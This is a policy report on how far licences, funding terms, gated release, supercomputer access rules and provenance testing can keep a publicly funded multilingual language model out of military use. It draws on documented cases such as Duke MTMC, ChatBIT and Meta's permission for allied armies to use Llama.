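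Such a search would not help with the contractor, whose code and customers are secret. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) distinguishes adoption of a licence from adherence to it. Researchers can now count how many models carry a RAIL licence, but they have very few tools for checking whether users obey it.

BLOOM's licence gives BigScience the legal right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise". This could work for a hosted model, whose operator can close an account. It is little use against a copy on an army's own server, because the licence gives BigScience no technical access to that copy.

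People are more likely than technical tests to reveal a breach. An employee might talk to a journalist, or the contractor might name the model in a sales brochure or a research paper. The consortium would then know of the use but might struggle to prove it if the evidence was classified.

### What could a court order?

The remedy for military use depends on how the consortium drafts the ban. US courts distinguish conditions of a copyright licence from covenants, which are only promises. If the ban is a condition, a user who breaks it loses permission to copy, and the owner can sue for infringement. If it is a covenant, the owner can sue for breach of contract.

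BLOOM's licence doesn't make clear whether its use restrictions are conditions of the copyright licence. It grants rights "subject to" its terms, but it also calls the copyright licence irrevocable and has no clause that ends it when someone breaks a use restriction. BigCode, a project that builds models for writing software, expressly made compliance with its use restrictions a condition of the grant. Even then, at least one US appeals court requires a connection between the condition and a right that copyright protects, such as copying or adapting a work. A ban on fine-tuning for military purposes would probably meet this requirement more easily than a ban on reading the model's answers in a command post. This drafting helps only if copyright protects the weights.

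Contract damages would be small, because they normally compensate for financial loss and the consortium gave the model away. The consortium would rather have a court order to stop the military use. It could ask for one, but a court has more discretion over such orders than over damages and may hesitate if an army already depends on the tool.

Someone also has to sue to enforce the licence. BLOOM's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so it is unclear which of the hundreds of researchers would go to court. The consortium in the running example may have dissolved by the time anyone discovers the tool. Its universities would have to pay lawyers to defend a principle, perhaps against a company that employs their graduates.

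As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued a user for breaking responsible-use terms, despite clear violations. Companies had closed some users' accounts. Meta had sent notices asking websites to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. The lack of lawsuits leaves the terms untested in court, but doesn't prove that they are void, since developers may have had commercial reasons not to sue.

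Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses directly. This is a reasonable approach to fraud or fake sexual images, which most legislatures want to stop. It is much less promising for a civilian-only clause, because few legislatures would forbid their own army from using a model that a foreign army can download.

### When the user is an army

Governments have legal protections that companies lack. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner can claim compensation when the federal government uses a work without permission, but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The same rule protects a contractor who copies the work for the government with its authorisation or consent. If a copyright claim against the US army succeeded, the army would therefore have to pay compensation but could keep using the model. A contract claim could also fail, because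 only officials with the right authority can bind the government, and an analyst who clicks "agree" probably lacks it.

A foreign army has a different defence, state immunity. Under international rules, courts generally do not hear claims against another state over its sovereign acts, though they may hear claims over its commercial ones. Buying a computer program can be commercial, but the consortium would be asking a German court to stop the program's use in analysing military intelligence, which is about as sovereign as an activity can be.

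State immunity does not protect the German army in German courts, or a private contractor acting for itself. The consortium's best case is therefore against a German company that downloaded the model from the official page, accepted the ban on military use by clicking, and then advertised a military product built on it. The case is weaker if the company used a reposted copy, and weaker still if the user is a foreign army that did its own fine-tuning.

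### Users who comply without a lawsuit

A licence can influence people who never expect to be sued. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telecoms company, instructs developers to apply the same restrictions to derivative models and to consult the company's open-source office before building a service. A large defence contractor is likely to have similarly careful lawyers, and its customers may also want a guarantee that nobody else can make a legal claim on the product. A ban that might not hold up in court may still be enough to make such a firm avoid the model, especially if a comparable one has no ban.

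Comparable models are usually available. A contractor who wants a multilingual model can use EuroLLM or Apertus under Apache 2.0, or a stronger one from a company. A ban on military use might then keep the consortium's work out of the army's tool, but the army would still get a tool built on another model.

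## Documented defence reuse of civilian models and datasets

The defence contractor in the running example is invented. A real case that fully matched it would meet four conditions:

1. Public money paid for the model, dataset or technique.
2. A civilian-only clause applied to the work.
3. The makers released the result.
4. An army, a defence ministry or an arms maker used it, and there is good evidence that it did.

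None of the cases in the table below meets all four criteria. Those with confirmed military use had no civilian-only clause. EuroLLM, a multilingual model supported by Horizon Europe, meets the first three criteria and would meet the fourth if any army confirmed using it.

"Use" can mean several things. Adoption means an organisation has built the model or data into tools it works with or sells. An experiment is a trial, such as fine-tuning a model for a military task or testing tracking software on a dataset. A citation in a paper or patent shows only awareness of earlier work, unless the document also reports using that work. A claim is rumour if no document from the user or the supplier supports it.

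| Case | Public money | Civilian-only clause | Release | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, a language model for the EU's official languages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not examined |
| Apertus, a Swiss language model | Yes | Not examined | Yes | Not examined |
| PLLuM, a Polish government language model | Yes | Not examined | Yes, with checks on applicants for at least one version | Not confirmed |
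| Bielik, a community-built Polish language model | Not examined | Not examined | Yes | Not confirmed |
| ROBORDER, an EU border-surveillance project | Yes | Yes | Not examined | Expected by the project, not confirmed |
| Duke MTMC, video of people on a university campus | At least partly, from the US Army | None known | Yes | Experiments at two Chinese military academies |
| Brainwash, webcam images from a café | Not examined | None known | Yes | Experiments at a Chinese military university |
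| Llama, as the basis of the chatbot ChatBIT | No | No, but Meta's own terms banned military use | Yes | Experiment by Chinese military researchers |
| Llama, in Lockheed Martin's tools | No | No, and Meta gave permission | Yes | Adoption by an arms maker |

"Not examined" marks a gap in the evidence gathered and implies nothing about whether an army uses the model.

### Public language models in Poland and elsewhere

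Poland's PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model) has much the same purpose as the consortium's invented model. The digital affairs ministry, which owns the results, allocated 14.5 million złoty to it in 2024 and secured another 19 million for 2025 (Lewkowicz, 2025). Interoperable Europe's *Poland Builds Open Source AI Assistant in Mobile Citizen Application* (2025) describes a plan to use PLLuM in the government's mObywatel app for an assistant that would explain administrative procedures in simple language.

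This is civilian work, though a defence ministry could use the same kind of assistant to answer letters from recruits.

PLLuM's makers keep some control over who gets the weights. According to the download page for one version, HIVE AI's *PLLuM 12b nc base 2507*, the project will process applicants' personal data to verify them, so the makers can see whether a known defence company has applied. The "nc" in the name appears to stand for non-commercial, which would rule out use in a contractor's product but not necessarily an army's own use.

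Bielik, Poland's other national model, grew out of a volunteer community rather than a ministry project (Sułkowski and Ulatowska, 2025, *Entrepreneurial strategies for national large language models*). *Bielik*, an article on the business site CEO.com.pl, promotes the model as small enough to run on an organisation's own computers "wherever state, banking or medical secrecy is involved". Armies also want models they can run on their own computers, but the article names no military user. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's AI strategy to 2039, *Resortowa strategia sztucznej inteligencji do roku 2039* (2024), assesses how ready the ministry is to adopt AI. The ministry's interest and the model's suitability make a military trial plausible, but they are not evidence that one took place.

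EuroLLM's Apache licence does not require users to report how they use the model, so a defence trial would probably become public only if the user or a supplier chose to disclose it. Sweden's GPT-SW3 and the Dutch GPT-NL are also candidates for a full case. Grading each would require the terms of its public funding and a statement from a defence user.

### Surveillance projects and arms makers as partners

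EU-funded work on drones, cameras and border surveillance might produce a fully documented case of defence reuse sooner than work on language models, because its products are closer to military equipment. But ROBORDER's plans for military users, the Joint Research Centre's review of Horizon 2020 projects and the dispute over Israeli firms all concern possible uses, not confirmed sales or deployments.

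A contract or product brochure that named the project, or a statement by a military buyer, would be better evidence. The reuse it documented might not involve a release, because an arms maker that had been a partner in the project could build on its own results without downloading anything. Such a case would fail the third condition, even though the arms maker would have had more direct access to the work than any outsider with a copy.

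### Duke MTMC and Brainwash

The clearest military uses of university data involve two collections of images of people going about their day. In 2014 researchers at Duke University in North Carolina used eight cameras to record about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. In 2016 they published more than 14 hours of this video as Duke MTMC (multi-target, multi-camera), so that others could develop software that follows several people from one camera to the next. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, analysed more than 100 papers that used the data and found more than twice as many citations from China as from the United States.

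Three of the papers he lists came from Chinese military institutions. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) published two in 2018 on detecting and tracking objects in video, and the Chinese army's Army Engineering University published one in 2019 on recognising the same person in different images. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that both universities tested software on the data, so they did more than cite it. These experiments are still far from a working military system, and the published papers don't show what the universities did next.

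Researchers at University College London worked on one of the NUDT papers. A university civil clause that required screening of research partners could have prevented that collaboration, but it could not have stopped NUDT from downloading the video.

Duke MTMC did not start as a purely civilian project, however. The US Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the dataset and for a 2017 follow-up, in which its creators wrote about "surveillance and security applications". A university that refused military money would have turned the project down before any data was collected, but one that asked only about purpose might have approved it, since police forces and campus security also want to track people across cameras.

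The Brainwash dataset contains 11,917 images taken over three days in 2014 by a public webcam in the San Francisco café of the same name. Researchers marked 81,973 heads in the images to train software to find people in crowded scenes. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) identifies two research projects at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) that used the images, in 2016 and 2017. The dataset's creators had dedicated the images to the public domain, so NUDT could use them without breaking a licence.

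### What withdrawal achieved

The creators had taken both datasets offline by early June 2019, after Harvey published his findings. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened next to Duke MTMC and to MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photos of public figures that Microsoft withdrew at about the same time. They gathered the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it, read about a fifth of them, and recorded which data each paper used.

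In the Duke sample, papers published in 2020 used the dataset or its derivatives 73 times. Scaling up the sample suggests roughly 365 uses in the year after the withdrawal. Some of the experiments may predate the withdrawal, because papers take months to appear, but that delay is unlikely to explain a whole year of publications.

Peng and colleagues could not find the original Duke video anywhere, so the withdrawal had some effect. But other researchers had already made new datasets from it. The best known, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped images of people, which a program could apparently cut out using the labels that came with the video. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post on the same research, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted 135 papers that used Duke data after the withdrawal. At least 116 of them used a derived dataset, and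 DukeMTMC-ReID was still free to download.

Microsoft's collection survived more completely, with full copies remaining on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents and on Archive.org. Twenty GitHub repositories also still offered models trained on it, and deleting photos does not change models already trained on them.

Use of withdrawn data may fall over a longer period. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier count. Part of the drop may be due to the search method, because the researchers had trouble finding any such projects through GitHub's own search and used Google instead.

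The creators also gave other researchers little reason to stop using the datasets. One of Duke MTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through the dataset's official channels, and the dataset's web page simply stopped working. Microsoft said it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". Someone who came across a derived copy might not have known anything was wrong with it.

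The datasets' licences did not prevent defence reuse. Duke MTMC's licence prohibited commercial use, which, as Peng and colleagues point out, does not include government use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it kept that limit. Some developers assume that a dataset's licence does not apply to models trained on it. A representative of Keras, a popular programming library, told users that trained models generally have their own licence.

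None of these counts separates military users from other users. They show that the data remained available to NUDT, but not that NUDT continued to use it.

Withdrawing a dataset can make its past military use harder to trace. After Brainwash went offline, Harvey found that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar no longer linked the dataset to the two papers in which NUDT, a military university, had used it.

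### From vision papers to surveillance patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to measure how often research on computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, leads to surveillance. *Nature* published it in 2025 under a new title. The study covers more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, and 23,000 patents that cite them.

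Six researchers closely read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. Across both groups, 68% dealt with human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only two of the 200 documents were exclusively about something other than people. Some authors concealed that their work involved people, perhaps without meaning to. One paper on classifying "objects" never mentioned people in its text, but a figure included the classes "person" and "person sitting" in tiny print.

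The team then used what it had learned to search all the patents by computer. It drew up a list of words that indicate surveillance, checked each word in ten randomly chosen patents and dropped the unreliable ones. "Store", for example, can mean a shop, but patents often use it for computer memory. A paper counted as contributing to surveillance if at least one patent citing it contained a word on the final list.

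Among papers cited by any patent, the share linked to surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by patents also grew, from 664 to 2,327, so the number linked to surveillance rose more than fivefold. The pattern was common across institutions. At 74% of those with at least ten patent-cited papers, most of these papers led to surveillance patents.

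The close reading is good evidence that vision researchers mostly work with data about people. The study is much weaker evidence about defence reuse, because its definition of surveillance is very broad. It includes the analysis of homes, offices and roads, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably count. The results also do not separate military patents from others or show which papers had public funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower category in its work on the field, covering algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups.

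The counting method may also exaggerate the trend. A paper qualifies if even one matching patent cites it, so a paper that 50 patents cite has many more chances to qualify than a paper that only one patent cites. If more patents cited each later paper, the share of qualifying papers would rise even if the mix of patents had not changed. A patent may also cite a paper without using its method, and many patents never become products.

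Other features of the study make the count too low. The database that linked patents to papers captured about 78% of the true links, and the search could not detect surveillance that patents described vaguely. Kalluri and colleagues therefore suggest that their findings may be a lower bound. That is reasonable for surveillance as they broadly define it, but not for military use.

Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Jathan Sadowski, who says the results show a close relationship between academic research and surveillance by armies, police forces and companies. A civilian-only clause would affect only military use. In a Trinity College Dublin announcement, Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the study, suggests that researchers could refuse surveillance work as conscientious objectors. A university civil clause makes such a refusal official, but it would still allow a professor to design a tracking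 system for the police.

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, look for military ties more directly, by examining who sponsors computer vision conferences. Sponsorship is useful evidence of who is interested in vision research, but it does not show whether a sponsor used a particular model or dataset.

### Llama and ChatBIT

The best-known military reuse of an open model involves Llama, a family of open-weight language models that Meta paid for without public money. Meta also chose the terms, which banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

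In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that some of the researchers worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The team fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to give commanders reliable information. They hoped to explore using it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

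*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that ChatBIT appeared to do well in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support. The researchers did not say whether the army had put the tool into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The evidence for an experiment is strong, but it does not show that Chinese forces use ChatBIT.

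Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, doubted that the ChatBIT project had achieved much. The team had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is not quite fair, because Llama had already been through the general training that uses those tokens. Her doubt about the result is easier to defend, because the researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some other models but did not explain how they had measured performance.

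Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company that the US government links to the army, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft. A third paper described using Llama to process data for the police, which is a security use but not a military one.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company had few ways to act on this because licences on published weights are hard to enforce. International bodies have also offered little help. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that forums on AI governance pay too little attention to the military use of open models.

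### Meta's permission for friendly armies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security. In the announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) presented responsible use of open models as good for global security.

Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the same day that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. The two companies had presumably agreed on this beforehand. This is a clear case of adoption, reported by the arms maker itself. Lockheed also mentioned writing code and improving business processes, tasks that a bank might also give the model.

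Other partners planned uses closer to combat. Fortune (2024) reported that Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations. Oracle was adapting it to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

Meta also opened Llama to the armed forces and security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions. Joel Kaplan wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government.

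Meta's ban came to resemble an export control that exempted friendly armies. It did not stop the Chinese researchers, but it may have had more influence on American contractors, who announced their products only after Meta gave permission. There is no way to know what they did privately before that.

The ban also lasted only as long as Meta wanted it to. The consortium in the running example could likewise waive a licence ban once its project ended.

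### What armed forces gain from open models

Open weights suit armies because armies can run the model without the supplier. According to Meta's Kaplan, governments can fine-tune Llama on their own sensitive data without sending it to an outside company, keep the model on classified networks and install specialised versions on devices in the field. Meta has an interest in making this case, but an intelligence service would probably agree with it.

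In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Dahlgren (2024) also argues that open models let several firms compete to maintain military AI systems, which will need retraining as conditions change. The developer of a closed model is unlikely to give the weights to a rival firm that wins the maintenance contract, so the army is tied to one supplier.

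The US Army has already paid heavily to avoid this problem with aircraft. According to Dahlgren, it turned down a $3.6 billion cheaper bid for a new assault aircraft because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open systems. The winner gave full access to the technical data that other firms would need for maintenance.

In the United States, Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux, open-source software that anyone can download. Few people would call Linux a military project because of this. Open-weight models could become an equally unremarkable part of military computing, and their civilian funders might never hear of it.

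The armed forces have been more guarded. A Pentagon spokesman told Reuters in 2024 that open models had both benefits and drawbacks. Hickey mentions battlefield assessment and planning tests of Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, both built around general-purpose models, but these tests do not show that either system depends on open weights.

Kaplan describes a 2025 pilot with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that combines AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. He also says more broadly that Llama has helped to improve decision-making in US military and security agencies, but he names no system and speaks for the supplier.

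The evidence from 2026, such as Korea University's SALUTE experiment and the marketing of Bielik, is weaker on whether armed forces rely on open models. Neither example shows that a force would struggle if these models disappeared. Even a force that depended on them would keep its existing copies and lose only future versions.

In 2024 Dahlgren urged the US Department of Defense to collect data on where its systems use open models. If the department had no such record, its own officials might have struggled to say how much it relied on these models.

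### Why the record is incomplete

In all the confirmed cases above, the evidence came from the user or the supplier. NUDT and the ChatBIT team published papers, and Lockheed Martin issued a press release. Nobody discovered these uses through a watermark or licence audit, and no funder learned of them from a project report. This supports the critics' claim that developers cannot detect military use by people who do not disclose it.

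Documented cases over-represent users with a reason to publicise their work. Academics, including those at military universities, publish to advance their careers, and companies advertise to win customers. An intelligence agency that downloaded a model and ran it on a closed network would have neither reason to disclose it.

Actual military use is therefore almost certainly higher than documented use, and the gap is probably widest for adoption. A research group can describe an experiment with general methods and harmless data, but describing a working intelligence tool might help an enemy. The dataset counts are also too low. Peng and colleagues treat theirs as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative, and most of their analysis does not cover use outside published research.

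Claims about how well the tools work are likely to be exaggerated. Suppliers have little reason to announce a failed trial, and the ChatBIT researchers had good reason to report a success. It is reasonable to assume that armies use more open models than they admit, but this does not mean the models have made much difference to them.

The lack of a confirmed military user for a particular model, such as EuroLLM, is weak evidence either way. An army could have tested it in secret, or may never have needed it because it could use Llama with Meta's permission or buy a stronger model from another company.

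## What funders can do before and after release

The consortium in the running example has to decide how to release its multilingual model after training it. Its funder can influence that decision, because the grant agreement already contains duties to publish and could also contain limits on publishing. Nobody can take published weights back, so a funder has more options before release than after.

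### Four ways to release the model

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What could stop the contractor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open weights | Nobody, apart from any licence terms | Nothing practical | The consortium gives up control |
| Download after identity checks | Applicants who accept the terms | A refused application, unless a copy is available elsewhere | Staff time, and delays for civilian users |
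| Hosted service only | Every account holder | A refused or closed account | Servers and support for as long as the service runs |
| No release | The consortium itself | It has no copy to work with | Public offices and researchers lose the model |

Identity checks give the consortium a direct contract with each person who downloads the model, which the grant agreement does not. They would catch a contractor that applied under its own name but would probably miss an engineer who applied as a private individual, because they don't establish how applicants plan to use the model.

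Gated access also fails if one approved person reposts the model files. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were on public sites within about a week.

The checks also take time. If 3,000 people applied in a year and each application took 20 minutes to check, the consortium would need 1,000 hours of staff time, more than half of one person's working year. Someone would have to keep checking applications after the grant ended.

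A hosted service keeps the weights on the consortium's servers, and users send in text and get answers back. The operator can see who holds each account and can close accounts. CSC, for example, can end access to its Aitta service immediately if a user breaks export-control rules. But the operator can't tell what a user intends, and a contractor that sent in ordinary news articles for summarising would look much like a newspaper doing the same.

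But hosting would discourage the contractor even without a ban, because an intelligence service is very unlikely to send secret reports to a university's server. It would also discourage some intended users, such as a municipal office that doesn't want to send residents' benefit files to an outside server. With open weights, the office could run the model on its own computers.

If the consortium releases nothing, it can still install the model for a few named public offices under individual contracts. This gives the consortium the closest control over use but excludes other researchers and any town without a contract.

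A cautious consortium could start with a hosted service, see who applies, and decide a year later whether to release the weights. A funder that wanted this would have to pay for the extra year.

### What it can cost to refuse a military user

A model's provider can refuse some military uses, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in a statement on 26 February that it would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

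The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its own contract, worth up to $200 million, and its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court over the label. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the president's order.

Anthropic already supplied the department and objected to only two uses, so a consortium that refused all military users would be going much further. The consortium would have no defence contract to lose, but it depends on public money, and a government that wanted the model could make later grants harder to get. A funder that expects beneficiaries to refuse military users should therefore require this in the grant agreement, so that beneficiaries can point to a legal duty.

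### The conflict with open-science duties

Beneficiaries of public grants have a duty to disseminate their results, which puts pressure on a consortium to release its model's weights openly. A consortium that restricted its model would have to rely on one of the exceptions to this duty, which cover intellectual property, security rules and other legitimate interests.

A download gate might not need an exception. The version of the agreement published by EIT defines open access as online access to research outputs "free of charge to the end-user", and its examples of outputs include software and algorithms. People who register and then download the weights for free have that access. A hosted service fits the definition less well, because users get the model's answers but not the model.

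EU law has similar exceptions for research data. *Conditions for re-use*, a chapter of the EU's Open Data Directive, makes "open by default" the starting point, but national policies must take account of intellectual property, personal data, confidentiality, security and commercial interests. OpenAIRE's *Should my research data be open*, a guide from a European open-science organisation, also mentions information whose disclosure could pose ethical risks. These rules apply more directly to the consortium's text collection than to its weights, but a funder would probably reason about both similarly.

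Few of the exceptions fit a wish to keep a model civilian:

- **Commercial interests** are probably the easiest to invoke, because the software company could say that it wants to sell access to the model. But this would also let it sell access to an army.
- **Personal data** could justify holding back a model that had memorised residents' letters. Once the consortium had fixed that problem, it would have no reason left to exclude the contractor.
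- **Security** is a good reason to keep a model from a hostile state. It is a poor reason to keep a German model from the German army, which could argue that its use of the model improves security.
- **Ethical risk** comes closest to the purpose of a civilian-only clause, but the consortium would have to persuade its funder that lawful defence use is an ethical risk.

A university with its own civil clause could argue that it has a "legitimate interest" in keeping its work away from arms makers. The phrase is broad enough to allow this, though no decision appears to have settled the question. The funder could avoid the uncertainty by stating in the call that a gated or hosted release counts as dissemination.

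### Computing time on public supercomputers

The consortium may need more computing power than its universities own, so it might apply for time on a public supercomputer. Hickey considers computing power the most promising of a model's inputs for telling civilian from military work. The supercomputer's owner can also attach conditions to its use.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, participating countries and private members, owns all or part of many of Europe's public supercomputers. It used to have a civilian-only rule. According to a presentation of its policies from Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing (ENCCS, 2021), it planned to sell up to 20% of computing resources to commercial users "exclusively for civilian applications".

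The law that set the current terms later in 2021 was looser. Its original text, available from EUR-Lex, required that use of EuroHPC machines "focus on civilian applications", without the word "exclusive". It also let the EU request direct access in cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

On 20 January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) replaced the paragraph and left out even the looser wording about a civilian focus. It also added "security-use needs" to the list of needs that the supercomputers should help to meet.

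A month earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025). It covers AI Factories, which offer support and computing time on supercomputers adapted for AI, and much larger planned sites called AI Gigafactories. Its preamble describes the Gigafactories as future "key infrastructure" for expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. A preamble does not oblige anyone to admit defence projects, but this one makes a return to civilian-only computing time unlikely.

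The general conditions for users now have little to do with purpose. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists three commitments: acknowledging the computing time in publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a final report. Individual calls can add others. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is still open, offers computing time for training large language models and emphasises ethical AI. That emphasis does not necessarily exclude military work, since the European Defence Fund has its own ethics screening.

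The EU would be in a weak position to restore a civilian rule for the Gigafactories through its own computing time. It will pay for up to 17% of a site's computing infrastructure and get a matching share of the time. Participating countries must contribute at least as much and also get time in proportion. If both paid 17%, a rule on the public share would leave about two-thirds of the machine's time uncovered.

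The EU may use its share of computing time to give free access to projects that build open frontier models. The Council of the European Union requires these models to be "made widely available" to public authorities and to the scientific and business communities in Europe. Defence ministries are public authorities and arms makers are businesses, so a consortium that accepted free computing time might not be allowed to deny them access to its model.

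### What the host of a supercomputer can enforce

A supercomputer's terms of use can still limit what its users do. LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer hosted by CSC in Finland, has no civilian-only clause, but people may use it only for the purpose they were given access for. CSC fixes that purpose before it opens an account, for example by approving a research plan. If CSC has good reason to suspect a breach, it can suspend the account without notice.

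Suppose the consortium's approved plan is to train a model for public services. If one of its researchers used the same project to fine-tune the model on military doctrine, the host could cut off access that day, which is much quicker than reducing a grant. But the rule depends on what the plan contains, so a team with an approved defence project would be within the terms.

The host also has some leverage over users who have already started work. In 2026, all LUMI users had to accept new terms on export controls and sanctions by 12 April or lose access.

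Those new terms create a problem for anyone who releases a model openly. The general terms require users to make research results public unless they have agreed otherwise. The annex on export restrictions, which LUMI (2026) treats as a binding part of the terms, prohibits users from transferring computing results to countries under export restrictions or sanctions. But an openly released model can be downloaded in those countries too, including Russia.

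The annex was probably written for deliberate transfers, but it makes no exception for publication, even though published material is largely exempt from the control lists. The consortium could reduce the risk by blocking downloads from sanctioned countries on its official page, though this would not affect reposted copies. It could also ask for advice before release, as the annex recommends. If the host suspects a breach of export law or sanctions, it must report it to Finland's foreign ministry.

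Terms on computing access have a more basic weakness. The host has most control over general training, which needs a large machine, but this training looks the same whether the eventual users are local governments or armed forces. Fine-tuning would reveal a military purpose, but the contractor can do it in days on its own single server.

### Tracing a model after release

Provenance tests are meant to show whether one model was derived from another. A tester without access to the models' internals can send the same prompts to both and compare the answers. Fine-tuning changes only part of a model's behaviour, so a derivative usually agrees with its parent more often than an unrelated model does.

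Suppose unrelated models predict the same next word as the consortium's model on about half of 1,000 test prompts. If each prompt were an independent coin toss, an unrelated model would usually match on between about 468 and 532 prompts, and would be very unlikely to match on 620, as a suspect model might. In practice, models trained on similar web text resemble each other, so testers need to compare the suspect model with several models known to be unrelated.

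*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) evaluated this approach on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. The test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives in the collection, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were real derivatives.

Testers can tell more reliably whether two models share an origin if they have both sets of weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of all 210 pairs of 21 open models. They identified every pair that shared an origin, including pairs in which developers had fine-tuned one or both models.

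False alarms become a serious problem in searches of large collections. Suppose that 200 of the roughly 1.9 million models on Hugging Face descend from the consortium's model, and that a test finds 85% of them but wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. The search would flag 170 real derivatives and about 1,900 unrelated models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be derivatives. The consortium could not accuse anyone on the first result, but it could retest the flagged models with more prompts or by comparing weights.

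Testers have no access to the contractor's tool on a closed military network, so lower error rates would not help there. A screenshot in a sales brochure contains far too few answers for a reliable test.

Provenance tests would be more useful where someone can demand access to the product. A funder could require beneficiaries to agree to tests of their later products, which would help if the software company in the consortium denied having used the model in a military tool. A court could order a test in a licence dispute. A defence ministry could require its suppliers to name the models they build on, and use provenance tests to check their answers.

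### Why nobody can filter out the military part

A developer can try to make a model less useful to armies by removing some material from its training data. Suppose an AI company leaves out material on cyberattacks, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored otherwise.

If the company's previous model had scored 30%, filtering would have removed only a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Such a modest effect is plausible because much of the skill hacking requires is ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a fault in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

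Hacking is easier to filter out of training data than summarising, because it has its own literature of attack code and write-ups that a developer can find and delete. Summarising has no such literature. To shorten either a benefits file or an intelligence report, a model has to work out who did what and when, drop repetition and keep anything that affects a decision. If the consortium removed the examples that teach this skill, job centres could no longer use the model.

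Translation and image recognition models also have both civilian and military uses. A model that translates a Ukrainian refugee's letter can translate an intercepted Ukrainian message, and one that finds trucks in photographs of a flood can find them in photographs of a front line. Hickey gives other examples, such as a medical model adapted for battlefield triage and a commercial logistics model adapted for military supply chains.

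The consortium could delete the specifically military content, such as unit names, weapon types and army abbreviations. But this is the easiest part for the contractor to put back, since its own documents and the army's are full of it. Filtering works best when the removed knowledge is hard to get elsewhere.

Researchers have also tried to build limits that survive further training into a model's weights. In general, such limits can make an ability harder to restore, but they do not reliably stop a skilled user who has the weights and enough time. Like filtering, they are hard to apply to summarising, because they need a distinct ability to block.

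### Separation, disclosure and review boards

A funder that can't restrict a model to civilian use can still try to keep the institution it funds civilian. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, recommends that institutions disclose military funding and keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding separate. It also recommends that students and junior researchers do classified work only if they have clearly opted in. The paper argues for these measures but does not test them.

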